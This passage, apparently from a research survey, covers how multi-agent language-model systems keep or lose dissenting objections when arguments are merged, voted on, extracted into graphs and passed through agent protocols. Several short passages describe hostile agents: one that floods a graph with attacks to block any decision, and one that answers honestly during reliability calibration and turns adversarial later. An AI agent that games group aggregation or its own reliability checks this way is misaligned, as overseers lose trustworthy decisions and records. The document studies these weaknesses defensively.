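- d: nobody has set a date for deleting old data

The agents all accept b, c and d as facts, but each thinks that only one of them rules out approval.

| | b attacks a | c attacks a | d attacks a | Grounded extension | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No | {b, c, d} | Rejected |
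| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No | {b, c, d} | Rejected |
| Agent 3 | No | No | Yes | {b, c, d} | Rejected |
| Majority | No | No | No | {a, b, c, d} | Accepted |
| Nomination | Yes | Yes | Yes | {b, c, d} | Rejected |

Only one of the three agents votes for each attack, so majority merging deletes all the attacks and accepts a, although every agent rejected it. The merged graph still contains the three facts, but nothing marks them as objections to a. The discursive dilemma has the same structure. A larger panel doesn't help, because if 100 agents each have a different objection, even a quota of two votes deletes all 100 objections.

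Majority merging can lose replies in the same way. Suppose three of five agents think an objection attacks the approval. Two of those three think one reply defeats the objection, and the third prefers a different reply. The other two agents see no attack. All five accept the approval, but the merged graph keeps the objection, which has three votes, and drops both replies, which have two votes and one.

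### Which agreements survive

Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, worked out which agreements among the agents are certain to survive merging. They use six conditions that a reasonable rule might meet:

| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | An attack that every agent reports survives | Deleting every attack |
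| Groundedness | An attack that no agent reports doesn't appear | Letting a moderator add attacks |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which agents report an attack | Dictatorship |
| Neutrality | If the same agents report two attacks, both survive or neither does | Nomination for security objections and majority for the rest |
| Independence | Whether an attack survives depends only on who reports that attack | Deleting an attack because it would complete a loop |
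| Monotonicity | An attack that survives would still survive with more support | Keeping only attacks that exactly one agent reports |

Groundedness has nothing to do with the grounded extension, despite the name. Quota rules meet all six conditions, and no other rules do.

The next table gives the main results.

| What all the agents agree on | Conditions on the rule | Rules that always preserve it | Number of arguments |
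|---|---|---|---|
| A certain set contains no conflicts | Groundedness | All of them | Any |
| A certain set is admissible (conflict-free and self-defending) | All except neutrality | Only nomination | At least 4 |
| The grounded extension isn't empty | Neutrality, independence | Only rules that give some agent a veto | At least as many as agents |
| The graph has no loops | Neutrality, independence | Only rules that give some agent a veto | At least as many as agents |
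| A certain argument is accepted | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | Only dictatorships | At least 4 |
| A certain set is the grounded extension | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | Only dictatorships | At least 4 |
| A certain set is a preferred extension | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | Only dictatorships | At least 5 |

Nomination also preserves stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. It therefore succeeds in the three-agent case, where {b, c, d} is a stable extension of every agent's graph because in each graph one of its members attacks a.

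An agent has a veto if the merged graph can contain only attacks that the agent reports. Loops make a veto necessary. Suppose the cases for three suppliers could attack one another in a circle, and each of three agents reports a different pair of the three attacks. Each agent can accept two of the cases. But each attack has two votes, so majority merging keeps all three attacks and the grounded extension is empty. A veto prevents this because the merged graph then omits the attack that the veto holder doesn't report.

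Such a veto is bad for preserving dissent because it lets its holder delete objections. If the project manager holds it, the security reviewer's attack is kept only if the project manager reports it too. Unanimity gives everyone a veto, so it would delete all three objections in the earlier example.

### Why only a dictatorship can guarantee acceptance

An accepted argument depends on some attacks being absent and on others, the replies, being present. A high quota can delete the replies, as in the five-agent case, and a low one can let in too many attacks. *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions (With Appendix)* (2021) gives an example of the latter in which three agents all accept an argument x:

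- Agent 1 thinks that x attacks y and z.
- Agent 2 thinks that z attacks x, but y attacks z.
- Agent 3 thinks that y attacks x, but z attacks y.

Nomination keeps all six attacks. Each argument then attacks the other two, and the grounded extension is empty, although nobody was careless or hostile.

Chen and Endriss prove that no quota avoids both problems. A group of agents is decisive for an attack if the merged graph includes the attack when exactly that group reports it. With four or more arguments, a rule that preserves acceptance must be neutral, so the same groups are decisive for every attack.

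Suppose everyone agrees that an objection attacks the approval. One group thinks that a certain reply defeats the objection, and all the other agents think that a different reply does. Everyone accepts the approval, so at least one of the replies has to survive the merge. So if a group isn't decisive, the rest of the agents are. A similar case with a loop shows that if two groups are decisive, the agents who belong to both are decisive too.

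Suppose that no agent is decisive alone. Then every group that leaves out just one agent is decisive, and so is the group of agents common to all of them. But that group is empty, so an attack that nobody reports would survive, which groundedness forbids. Some agent must therefore be decisive alone, and so controls every attack.

The theorem concerns what rules can guarantee, so it doesn't show how often a majority or nomination rule would fail in practice. It also assumes independence, so rules that consider the whole graph can avoid its result. Chen and Endriss mention one family of such rules that searches for a merged graph close to all the individual ones, though the search is impractically slow for large graphs. The theorem also covers only rules that return one merged graph. A system could instead store every attack with the names of the agents who reported it, and apply a quota only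 when it calculates the decision. Majority merging would still wrongly approve the architecture in the three-agent case, but a reader could see all three objections and notice the problem.

### The price of nomination

Chen and Endriss see some appeal in nomination because it counts any conflict that at least one member raises. But it also lets one agent add attacks at will. If a careless agent mistakes an irrelevant fact for an objection, the approval falls unless someone attacks that fact. A hostile agent can do more damage. With four arguments, it can report all 12 possible attacks, which leaves the grounded extension empty whatever the other agents report.

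Sadowski and Chudziak warn that in their memory system, a perspective that attacks everything reduces the graph to mutual conflict. They instruct the language model to attack selectively. In four test queries with three perspectives, it produced zero, two, three and six attacks out of a possible six. This suggests that the model doesn't attack indiscriminately, but four queries without a hostile agent are a very limited test.

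Nomination doesn't ensure that objections win, either. Suppose one agent rejects the architecture because of encryption but thinks an audit report settles the worry about logs. Another rejects it because of the logs but thinks the report settles the worry about encryption. Nomination keeps both replies, so the report defeats both objections and the merged graph accepts the architecture, even though both agents rejected it. This is a good result if each agent was right about the worry it thought the report settled, and a bad one if each was wrong. Either way, both objections stay in the graph, where someone can check them.

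One compromise is to let each agent decide alone only on attacks within its expertise, so the security reviewer's attack about encryption would need no other votes. Chen and Endriss cite Li's result that such expert rights conflict with basic efficiency requirements if the merged graph must always have a stable extension.

Some systems built on language models keep every attack but give each argument a strength. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, merge graphs by keeping any link that at least one agent has. Their program groups similar arguments that attack or support the same target, then takes the average or the maximum of their base scores. With averaging, an objection that only one agent raises can get a higher score than one that two agents share. If two agents raise the same objection and it scores 0.7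 in one graph and 0.2 in the other, the merged objection gets 0.45, while an objection that only one agent raises, also scored 0.7, keeps its score.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a similar system, has a separate model score every argument. In one example, that model gave two bad arguments scores of 0.05 each. Ng and colleagues suggest that this scoring could also limit the influence of hostile agents, but they leave the test to future work. An agent might still have an effect by raising many weak objections. Under the DF-QuAD formula, ten separate objections with a strength of 0.05 each have a combined strength of 0.40, enough to lower the score of an approval with no supporting arguments from 0.5 to 0.3. Grouping similar arguments would prevent an agent from adding weight by repeating one objection, but the agent could still invent ten different ones.

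### Voting on arguments instead of attacks

Another approach gives every agent the same graph and lets them vote on the arguments. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) compares this to a jury, whose members judge the arguments presented by the prosecution and defence but don't add their own. No agent can delete an attack by leaving it out of its own graph, but the objection has to be in the shared graph before the vote.

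In opinion-based argumentation, each participant votes to accept or reject each argument, or abstains, and a program combines the votes with the attacks between arguments. *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation* (Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, two of which treat a lone objection in opposite ways.

Attack removal scores each argument by roughly the share of its votes that are favourable, then deletes any attack from a lower-scoring argument on a higher-scoring one. If four of the five compliance agents accept the approval and reject the objection, the approval scores 0.8 and the objection 0.2, so the attack is deleted and the approval stands. If the four instead agree that the file contains no evidence of encryption, the objection scores 1, so its attack survives and the approval falls. This happens even if the four consider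 the point irrelevant.

Collective satisfaction does not change the attacks between arguments. It lists the sets of arguments that can be accepted together, such as the preferred extensions, and picks the one that best matches the votes. In a graph that contains only the approval and the unanswered objection, the only preferred extension contains the objection. The method therefore returns the objection even if four agents vote against it, and they can change the result only by adding a reply to the graph.

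Rossie and colleagues tested which methods recover the truth in 726 artificial graphs. Each graph had at least two preferred extensions, and they randomly chose one as the true one. They generated groups of 100 voters that differed in average reliability, the share of arguments on which a voter matches the truth. At 60% reliability, the collective satisfaction method that adds up voters' agreements and subtracts their disagreements scored above 95%. With five voters, it scored roughly 50% to 60%, while a simple majority vote on each argument scored about zero.

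The paper gives two figures for the majority vote with 100 voters, 25% and about 70%, and the higher one is more plausible. If 100 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about a single argument roughly 97% of the time, but right about all 15 arguments in a graph only about 67% of the time. Attacks between arguments improve the majority's accuracy on the whole graph because they rule out most combinations of mistakes.

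This is good evidence for using the attacks as well as the votes, but the test favours methods that do so, because the truth is always one of the consistent sets. The voters also make random errors, whereas language models tend to make the same errors as each other. Most of the methods improved markedly only above 60% reliability, so they offer little help when one agent is right and the rest are wrong.

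Neither method lets voters say that an objection is true but irrelevant. *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2023) allows this by having participants rate both the statements and the links between them. In the paper's example, a town debates whether a new sports centre would spoil a neighbourhood's historical character. Three residents rate that link 0.2, 1 and 0.6. The average, 0.6, would hide their disagreement.

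Voters can also misreport their opinions. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016) studied three ways of combining votes on a shared graph. They found trade-offs between meeting logical criteria and both resisting manipulation and producing outcomes that suit the voters' preferences.

### Which principles people accept

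Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, asked 400 people in the United States how committees should handle divided votes on arguments. In one story, a committee of ten considers whether the government should stock up on flu medicine. An expert recommends it, but journalists say the expert has a financial interest in the manufacturers, and the expert's employer denies this. Six members believe the employer and four believe the journalists.

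Participants chose between two outcomes. Under the plurality principle, the committee adopts the position with the most votes and recommends the medicine. Under the compatibility principle, the committee may not accept anything that a member rejects or reject anything that a member accepts, so it declares itself undecided and postpones the decision.

Plurality won 64% of responses. Its support was 59% when the decision would harm someone, such as a footballer facing a ban, and 68% otherwise. Support was also lower when the vote was 6–4 (58%) than when it was 9–1. The paper gives 64% for 9–1 votes, but the overall average implies about 70%. Compatibility had no significant lead in any version of the experiment.

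Supporters of the compatibility principle argue that every member can defend the result in public. But telling participants that all members would have to defend the decision, or share the blame for a mistake, made no significant difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the minority's discomfort against everyone's discomfort at having to defend indecision. After a 6–4 vote, plurality causes less total discomfort if defending indecision is more than 40% as unpleasant as defending a position one opposed.

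The experiment shows that most people don't want a single objection to block a decision, which counts against using nomination to decide. It shows much less about whether nomination is a good way to store objections, because participants could only override the minority or leave the question undecided. They couldn't recommend the medicine and also record that four members doubted the expert's independence.

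## How well do argumentation systems built on language models retain dissent?

An argumentation framework keeps every argument entered into it, but agents argue in ordinary language. A language model usually has to convert their discussion into a graph of arguments and attacks before a program can compute a result. The model can omit an objection during this conversion. Even an objection that is in the graph may never reach the user, who often sees only the result.

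### Removing an argument and recomputing

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several expert agents answer the same question. Each expert's answer becomes the root of a tree, and the experts add arguments that support or attack it. A coordinating model gives every argument a base score. A gradual method, DF-QuAD by default, then computes the strength of each root, and the system selects the strongest answer.

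Jin and colleagues can treat the tree as a causal model because fixed equations determine every argument's strength. To test an argument, the program deletes its link to the argument above it, keeps all the base scores unchanged and recomputes the root's strength.

In the same kind of test on the compliance case, removing the objection raised the approval's strength from 0.34 to 0.50, and removing the audit report lowered it to 0.10. ARGORA's trees include rival answers, so the test can also show whether the decision would change. If "reject" had a strength of 0.2, approval would still win without the objection but lose without the report. The decision would then depend on the report, and a reader who doubted it would know to recheck the report.

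This result is exact for the calculation, but it can't show what the experts would have said if nobody had mentioned the audit.

ARGORA also produces a technical report that lists the graphs, scores and effects of deletions, so a reader can recover a losing objection that was added to a tree. However, two steps could remove or disable an objection. The first is a repetition filter, which drops a new argument if its text is too similar to that of nearby arguments, including those one level up. "The file shows encryption" and "the file does not show encryption" share most of their words, so the filter might discard an objection because it resembles the claim it denies.

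The second step is an override. The coordinating model also judges the answers from a compressed transcript, without seeing the graph. If it prefers a different answer from the graph's with enough confidence, the program looks for a single link whose deletion would change the graph's result to match. That link may be an objection to the answer the model prefers. The technical report records the override, but the objection no longer counts in the final scores.

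### Objections behind a list of requirements

In *ArgRE*, five agents negotiate software requirements, each with its own concern, such as safety, efficiency or energy use. A model sorts the log of their discussion into proposals, critiques and refinements (revised proposals). Three fixed rules determine which statements attack which: a critique attacks the proposal it rejects, a refinement attacks the version it replaces, and a refinement attacks the critique it answers. The program then computes the grounded extension and turns the accepted proposals and refinements into requirements. It leaves out critiques, even accepted ones, because they don't describe anything for engineers to build.

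A losing objection therefore appears in the graph but not in the list, and the system attaches a trace to each requirement. In one example, the safety agent wants to allow a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor data, and the efficiency agent objects that the car must plan its next move within 30 milliseconds. They settle on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, a thorough one in the background and a fallback. A reader can follow the trace back to the objection to see why the safety agent gave up its original limit.

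Treating "replaces" as an attack also causes a problem in this example. The final design defeats the first revision, which had defeated the original proposal. A model inferred one further attack, from the efficiency agent's final acceptance to its own first critique. Together, these attacks defeat both attackers of the original proposal, so its 500-millisecond limit returns to the grounded extension alongside the design that replaced it. *ArgRE* merges the two in a later step. Without the inferred attack, the grounded extension would contain the first critique instead of the original proposal, and the record would show that objection as upheld rather than defeated.

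Three raters scored from 1 to 5 how well each version of the system justified its requirements. *ArgRE* averaged 4.32, and a version that merged proposals by priority, without argumentation, averaged 3.07. This is weak evidence because the raters compared only 21 pairs of requirements and agreed poorly with one another (an agreement score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also saw *ArgRE*'s graph and traces but only a bare list from the other version, which could hardly have scored as well on explicit reasons. On average, the graph contained a complete trace for 40.9% of accepted requirements, but for only 19.0% in the self-driving case.

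*ArgRE*'s requirements satisfied 84.7% of the applicable clauses in standards such as ISO 26262 for car safety, down from 98.2% without argumentation. According to the paper, this happens because later refinements replace earlier ones. If the first revision satisfies a clause and the final version doesn't repeat the point, the clause goes unmet, even though the graph still contains the text that would have satisfied it.

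Unanswered critiques probably contributed to the fall in coverage too, by removing some requirements. About 85% of the attacks in the paper's graphs are critiques of proposals, 9% are replacements and 6% are answers to critiques. An average graph has 9.2 attacks, so it contains about eight critiques and fewer than one answer. The fall in coverage was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

An optional round lets agents from separate negotiations challenge each other, which creates mutual attacks. In the self-driving case, the fast check conflicted with a limit on power use. The grounded extension accepted neither, and the system flagged the gap for a human. With preferred extensions and a ranking of priorities, the system kept the fast check and postponed the power limit. Across all five test projects, average coverage was 78.3% with the grounded extension and 86.2% with preferred extensions.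 Coverage was higher with preferred extensions partly because the system settled conflicts that the grounded extension left visible.

### Combining perspectives or showing the conflict

Sadowski and Chudziak's memory system, which combines the surviving perspectives, selects a single survivor or reports a deadlock, puts rejected views into the answer itself. The table shows how the attacks decided between these outcomes for four questions about one client:

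| Question | Attacks | Surviving perspectives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | Relationship, risk, finance | Combines all three |
| Should we offer the client's subsidiary similar terms? | 2 | Risk, finance | Combines two |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | Risk | Gives the risk view |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | None | Shows all three as a conflict |

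The sample answer to the third question names both rejected perspectives and explains, for example, that lost profit margin measures financial performance rather than risk. The answer to the fourth gives all three recommendations and leaves the choice to the team. In both cases, a reader can find the dissent without opening the graph.

The result for the first question, whether the discount was a good decision, is less reassuring. No perspective attacked another, and the system combined the answers. But when Sadowski and Chudziak describe the design, they use a similar question, whether the client's renewal was a success, as an example where the perspectives are incompatible and the system must not invent a consensus. The perspectives on the discount may have complemented each other, or the model may have missed a conflict, and the attack graph would look the same in both cases.

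Information can also disappear before anyone asks a question. Each perspective stores only the observations that matter to its goals, and the shared log of raw observations is temporary, so an observation that no perspective stored would be lost. This did not happen in the test, where each of the eight observations was stored by at least one perspective.

The demonstration covers only those eight observations and four questions, involves no users, and does not compare the system with a simpler one. Sadowski and Chudziak do not claim that the system improves decisions.

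### Counting objections without their reasons

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) avoids extraction by having the agents label their own moves. Three models discuss a question for three rounds, and each move proposes an answer, challenges one or concedes to one. A program ignores the accompanying text and counts how often each agent's moves favour each answer. It weights these counts by the agent's reliability, which it estimates from about 25 questions with known answers.

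For a yes-or-no question, the weights are the same log-odds as in the jury theorem with unequal voters. A reliability of 0.6 gives a weight of +0.41 and a reliability of 0.2 gives −1.39, so support from an agent that is usually wrong counts against an answer. If two agents with a reliability of 0.2 favour approval and one with a reliability of 0.6 opposes it, the total weight for rejection is 0.41 + 2 × 1.39 = 3.19. This corresponds to a probability of about 96% for rejection, so the system chooses the lone dissenter's answer.

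The method is meant for groups in which some members persistently argue for wrong answers. Stan and Napoletano tested it on groups of three agents, two of them adversarial. The table's last column shows the fullest version of their method, which also learns the pattern of each agent's errors.

| Questions | Majority vote | Standard regression on the same counts | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|
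| True-or-false claims | 36.9% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 20.9% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| MMLU (four-option exam questions) | 43.3% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

These are large improvements over voting, but most of the gain comes from learning which agents to distrust, which ordinary regression can also do. Without adversaries, the fullest version beat the majority vote on true-or-false claims by only 2.4 points. The protection also depends on adversaries behaving consistently, because an agent that answers honestly during calibration and turns hostile later keeps its good reputation until someone measures its reliability again.

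Discussion made the attack more effective because honest agents gave in to the adversaries' challenges. On true-or-false claims with two adversaries, a simpler version of the method was correct about 74% of the time after the full discussion and 93% of the time when it used only first-round answers.

The record of moves shows who challenged which answer, but a reader needs the transcript to find out why. The weights also apply to agents rather than to individual objections. If the security reviewer had answered most of the calibration questions wrong, its objection would count as evidence for approval, even if the file contained no evidence of encryption.

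### Whether the graph improves the answer

Accuracy is the best-tested property of these systems. With three GPT-4o-mini experts, ARGORA beat the best of four simpler baselines on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on two. Its largest gain was 5.6 points, on questions that invite common misconceptions. When the experts disagreed, using the graph instead of choosing the answer with the highest base score corrected more answers than it made wrong on six of the seven benchmarks.

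A November 2026 evaluation by Han and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that an argument graph can also make answers worse. They collected 2,186 cases from six debate datasets, with tasks such as predicting the winner of a debate or a Supreme Court case:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM: an earlier method in which a model writes and scores arguments for and against a claim | 64.6% |
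| The model answers directly | 74.4% |
| A separate decision model, which gives each answer a probability | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg: Han and colleagues' method, starting from a neutral score | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, starting from the decision model's probability | 78.4% |

The graph therefore improved the decision model's score by 1.4 points. It helped most when the model's confidence was low. When confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

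The calculation itself seems useful. When a language model gave its own verdict from the same graph and scores, it was right 75.1% of the time, about three percentage points less often than the formula. A model can evidently read an objection in a graph and still give it the wrong weight.

Qnt-Arg's graph would make a poor record of dissent, though. For each speaker, a model writes one argument based on what the speaker said, and it may add its own reasons. It then writes one supporting and one attacking argument from the speaker's perspective. A speaker who raised three objections gets only one first-level argument, and the graph may contain an objection the speaker never made. This is acceptable for predicting a winner, but a compliance record built this way could attribute invented objections to the security reviewer.

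### Attacks that never reach the graph

Han and colleagues' second method, Qlt-Arg, checks claims against retrieved documents. A model identifies contradictory pairs, and the more credible document in each pair attacks the other. If their credibility scores are equal, the program records no attack, so the graph omits the contradiction. With ten retrieved documents per claim, the grounded extension excluded nothing in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Because these graphs have no loops, the extension excludes nothing only when there are no attacks. Some of the documents may have agreed, but the 73% comes from CONFACT, a dataset about conflicting evidence.

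The final model receives all the documents, including the defeated ones, and returns a verdict. On CONFACT it was right 80.3% of the time when it also received the credibility scores and the list of accepted documents. It was right 76.7% of the time with the list but not the scores, slightly less than the 78.2% with neither.

Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, measured how often software recognises an attack, meaning one statement that objects to another. Their system turns a risk assessment written by a team of agents into a graph. One model extracts the statements, and a smaller classifier labels each pair as support, attack or unrelated. On short texts annotated by people, the classifier found 69.6% of the attacks, and 88.9% of the links it labelled as attacks were correct.

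Extracting the statements introduces further errors. On student essays, the extraction model recovered 85% of statements with exactly the right boundaries. If agents' reports are about as difficult and the errors are independent, the chance of capturing both statements and the attack between them is 0.85² × 0.70, or about 51%. The true figure may be higher, since a statement with slightly wrong boundaries can still make sense. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from argument summarisation, where models did well on individual subtasks but worse when a pipeline chained them together.

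In the risk assessment, the graph had only one attack for every 12 supporting links, although the agents were told to disagree where their expertise gave them reason to. The same software found one attack for every four supporting links in a 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, so it can detect attacks when a text has many. Cakar and Kristensson attribute the shortage to the type of document, since later sections of a risk report build on earlier ones, and to language models' tendency to continue in line with what they have just read. The classifier's mistakes can't explain most of the shortage, because correcting for its error rates on the test texts changes the ratio only to about one in nine.

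The way the agents write the report may also hide objections. Each "expert" is a pair of agents, one that proposes ideas and one that criticises them. Another agent summarises their exchange as a section of the report, and a coordinator reviews the section before adding it. The extraction model receives only the finished report, and the system does not save the internal exchanges. If the summary omits the critic's objection, readers cannot find it in the graph or the stored messages.

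The confidence threshold can also affect how many conflicts a system records. *ArgRE* has a model look for conflicts between separate negotiations but keeps only those with a confidence of at least 0.85. None reached that threshold in the main experiments. Lowering it to 0.50 added 18 attacks in the self-driving case and nine in a bookkeeping project. The paper doesn't establish how many of these were real conflicts, so the lower threshold may have recovered lost objections, added false ones or both.

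### Checking the graph

Developers often have a second language model review the graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* by inserting structural faults into human-annotated argument graphs of 112 short texts. The faults included missing fields, duplicate identifiers, links to nonexistent arguments and loops of supporting links. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 96% to 100% of each type in at least one of three attempts.

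It did worse on correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112 (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical attempts on 6.2%. One of its errors was to read a premise that blocks an argument, such as "The audit did not cover the backups", as one that supports it. The model wrongly objected to about eight of the 58 graphs with such premises (13.8%) and about three of the other 54 (5.6%), so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a system that revises every graph the model rejects might damage the subtler objections first.

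An ordinary program can find all these structural faults without false alarms in about a millisecond, while the model takes almost three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks first, then using a solver to test whether the main claim survives the attacks. Models would review only what remains. They would debate uncertain cases, and people would handle those the debate can't settle. Bąba and Chudziak tested the exact checks and the model reviewer, but not the full sequence.

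One of the exact checks tests whether every statement in the graph occurs in the source text. This would catch an invented objection but not a missing one. If the extraction model omits the security reviewer's objection, the graph can still be well formed. To find the omission, a person or another model has to compare the graph with the discussion.

### Can readers find the objection?

The table separates what researchers measured from where a reader would have to look for a losing objection.

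| Source | What the researchers measured | Where the losing objection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Accuracy, and how often the graph corrected or spoiled an answer | In the argument tree and technical report, with its effect on the score |
| *ArgRE* | Rated justification, compliance coverage and completeness of traces | In the graph and traces, but not in the list of requirements |
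| Sadowski and Chudziak | Only which perspectives survived in four test questions | In the answer itself, at least in the two published samples |
| Stan and Napoletano | Accuracy, reliability of confidence estimates and resistance to adversaries | In the record of moves, without the reason |
| Han and colleagues | Accuracy | In the graph or the retrieved documents, if the system stores them |

None of these studies showed people the output and asked them who had objected, what they had objected to, and why. *ArgRE* came closest, but its raters scored whether the material contained an explicit rationale and did not have to find a particular objection. Jin and colleagues leave open whether their explanations improve users' understanding or trust.

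Vasileiou and colleagues see the same gap across the field. Current benchmarks test separate tasks such as extraction. They don't measure how easily people can find and correct a mistake in an argument graph, or whether doing so takes longer than working without the system. Even *ArgRE*'s fairly small graphs contain about 20 arguments on average, and an engineer who has no reason to doubt an approval won't know which of them to open.

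## What must a decision record contain for dissent to be usable later?

An engineer who takes over an approved system might read a one-page record of what the group decided, why, and despite which objections, but probably won't search a graph of 20 arguments for an objection. The agents that produce this record may run on different companies' software and communicate through shared protocols. If so, whether an objection reaches the engineer depends partly on whether those protocols give agents a way to include it in their messages.

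### Dissent in agent protocols

Kang and Diponegoro checked five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, for six features that a group of agents needs to govern itself: membership (who may take part), deliberation, voting, dissent preservation, escalation to a human, and an audit log that lets someone reconstruct the decision. None of the protocols fully provides any of these features.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Features it provides in part |
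|---|---|---|
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | Connecting agents to tools and data | Audit |
| A2A (Agent2Agent) | Finding other agents and giving them tasks | Membership |
| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Routing messages across a network | None |
| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit |

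None of the five provides a way to vote, preserve dissent or escalate to a human. ACP comes closest to handling dissent, because an agent can formally reject a proposal. But the rejection is part of a negotiation between two parties and doesn't enter the record of a group's decision.

For the compliance panel, Kang and Diponegoro sketch the message that the protocols lack:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
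| Claim | c-041, from the agent that proposed the architecture |
| Agent | The objector, in this case the security reviewer |
| Position | Strong opposition, scored −0.8 |
| Rationale | A reason, which the example cuts off after "Insufficient evidence for" |
| Preserved in | The number of the decision record that the dissent belongs to |

With the rationale written out, a reader could learn who objected, to what and why. But the dissent message has no field for the majority's reply or for a condition for reopening the decision. A separate "challenge" message contains the reviewer's point about encryption and a flag that evidence is required. The dissent message doesn't link to that challenge, so a reader would have to match the two by claim number.

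In the same example, the panel sends the decision and the dissent to a human executive if the agents' mean confidence falls below 0.6. A lone objector can't trigger this when the others are confident. If four agents have a confidence of 0.9 and the reviewer has a confidence of 0, the mean is still 0.72.

### Carrying a message and enforcing its meaning

Agents can already send a dissent record through A2A or MCP, because a message can hold any content. But the protocols don't interpret that content, so a coordinating agent could follow every protocol rule and still announce "approved" without mentioning the reviewer's dissent it received.

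If the protocol defined a dissent record, a receiving program could refuse any decision that arrived without one. Tools from different vendors could also display objections without custom code for each pair of systems. But a program still couldn't easily check whether the coordinator had summarised the reviewer's dissent fairly.

Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that their "partial" ratings involve judgment and that their six features come from Western organisational theory, so other traditions might produce a different list. They also assess only what each specification contains, but developers can build dissent preservation on top of a protocol that doesn't include it.

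MCP and A2A have both changed since. A new MCP specification took effect on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). None of the changes detailed in Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) concerns voting or dissent. If anything, MCP now supports audits less well. The new version removes sessions, which were part of the reason for MCP's "partial" rating, and begins to phase out built-in logging in favour of outside tools.

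A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, in August 2026. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists additions in version 1.0, such as signed agent descriptions, but none for dissent. It also says ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, so two of the five protocols in the comparison were already merging.

Dissent records are most likely to enter either protocol through an extension. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent can declare support for a custom function in its "Agent Card", a file that describes its abilities, and that clients can require that function from the agents they work with. A company could therefore refuse to use agents that don't support dissent records. In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed an A2A extension for governance.

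### Deliberative Collective Intelligence

In March 2026, Prakash built dissent preservation on top of existing protocols in a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), using software that supports both A2A and MCP. DCI has four agents. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer looks for new options, the Challenger tests them and the Integrator combines the results.

Agents in DCI have to label each contribution as one of 14 moves:

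| Purpose | Moves |
|---|---|
| Define the problem | Frame, clarify, reframe |
| Widen the options | Propose, extend, spawn (start a side discussion) |
| Test ideas | Ask, challenge |
| Connect ideas | Bridge, synthesize, recall (bring back the result of a side discussion) |
| Use evidence | Ground (tie a point to evidence), update (revise one's own view) |
| Close the discussion | Recommend |

A move also has a target, such as another agent's proposal, and a purpose, such as testing a hidden assumption. If an agent's output doesn't fit the format, the program rejects it and prompts the agent again. The labels make objections easy to find later because a program can list every challenge to a proposal without interpreting free text.

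The agents share a workspace, a structured document with a section for "tensions". Each entry lists the conflicting positions, the evidence for each and what would settle the conflict. For the compliance panel, the conflict might be between "approve now" and "approve after proof of encryption", and an audit report would settle it.

A session runs through nine stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
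| 0 | The program sets the problem, the criteria and a maximum number of rounds, two by default |
| 1 | Each agent submits its own ideas privately |
| 2 | The program merges duplicates and groups the rest into at most five options |
| 3 | The agents support or challenge each option and add evidence |
| 4 | They revise, merge or drop options until at most three finalists remain |
| 5 | They score the finalists on each criterion |
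| 6 | The session closes if one option leads clearly, has enough support or faces only non-fatal objections. Otherwise it returns to stage 3 |
| 7 | If no rounds remain, the program forces a decision |
| 8 | The program writes the decision packet |

The private first stage protects early dissent from peer pressure, but the merging in stage 2 can discard that dissent, as ARGORA's repetition filter can. If the program treats "approve" and "approve after proof of encryption" as duplicates, the reviewer's condition disappears before anyone discusses it.

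In stage 5, an option's total score is

Total = Σ w × Σ (s × c × e × φ),

where the outer sum runs over the criteria and the inner sum over the agents. Here w is the weight of the criterion, s the agent's score for the option, c its confidence, e the strength of its evidence and φ how well its expertise fits the criterion. A security reviewer therefore counts for more on security. But an agent with a confidence of 0.4 has half the influence of an otherwise identical agent with 0.8, which puts objections that begin as doubts at a disadvantage.

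To force a decision, the program first looks for the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. If that doesn't produce a single winner, it tries the option with the smallest worst-case regret, then the one that is good enough under the widest range of conditions. As a last resort, the Integrator picks one of the top two. A fallback rule produced the decision in 51% of sessions, and the packet contains a flag that shows when this has happened.

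The decision packet has five parts:

- the chosen option, with its rationale and evidence
- residual objections, meaning challenges that nobody resolved
- a minority report with the dissenting agents' positions, reasons and confidence
- the next actions
- reopen triggers, such as new evidence or a changed assumption

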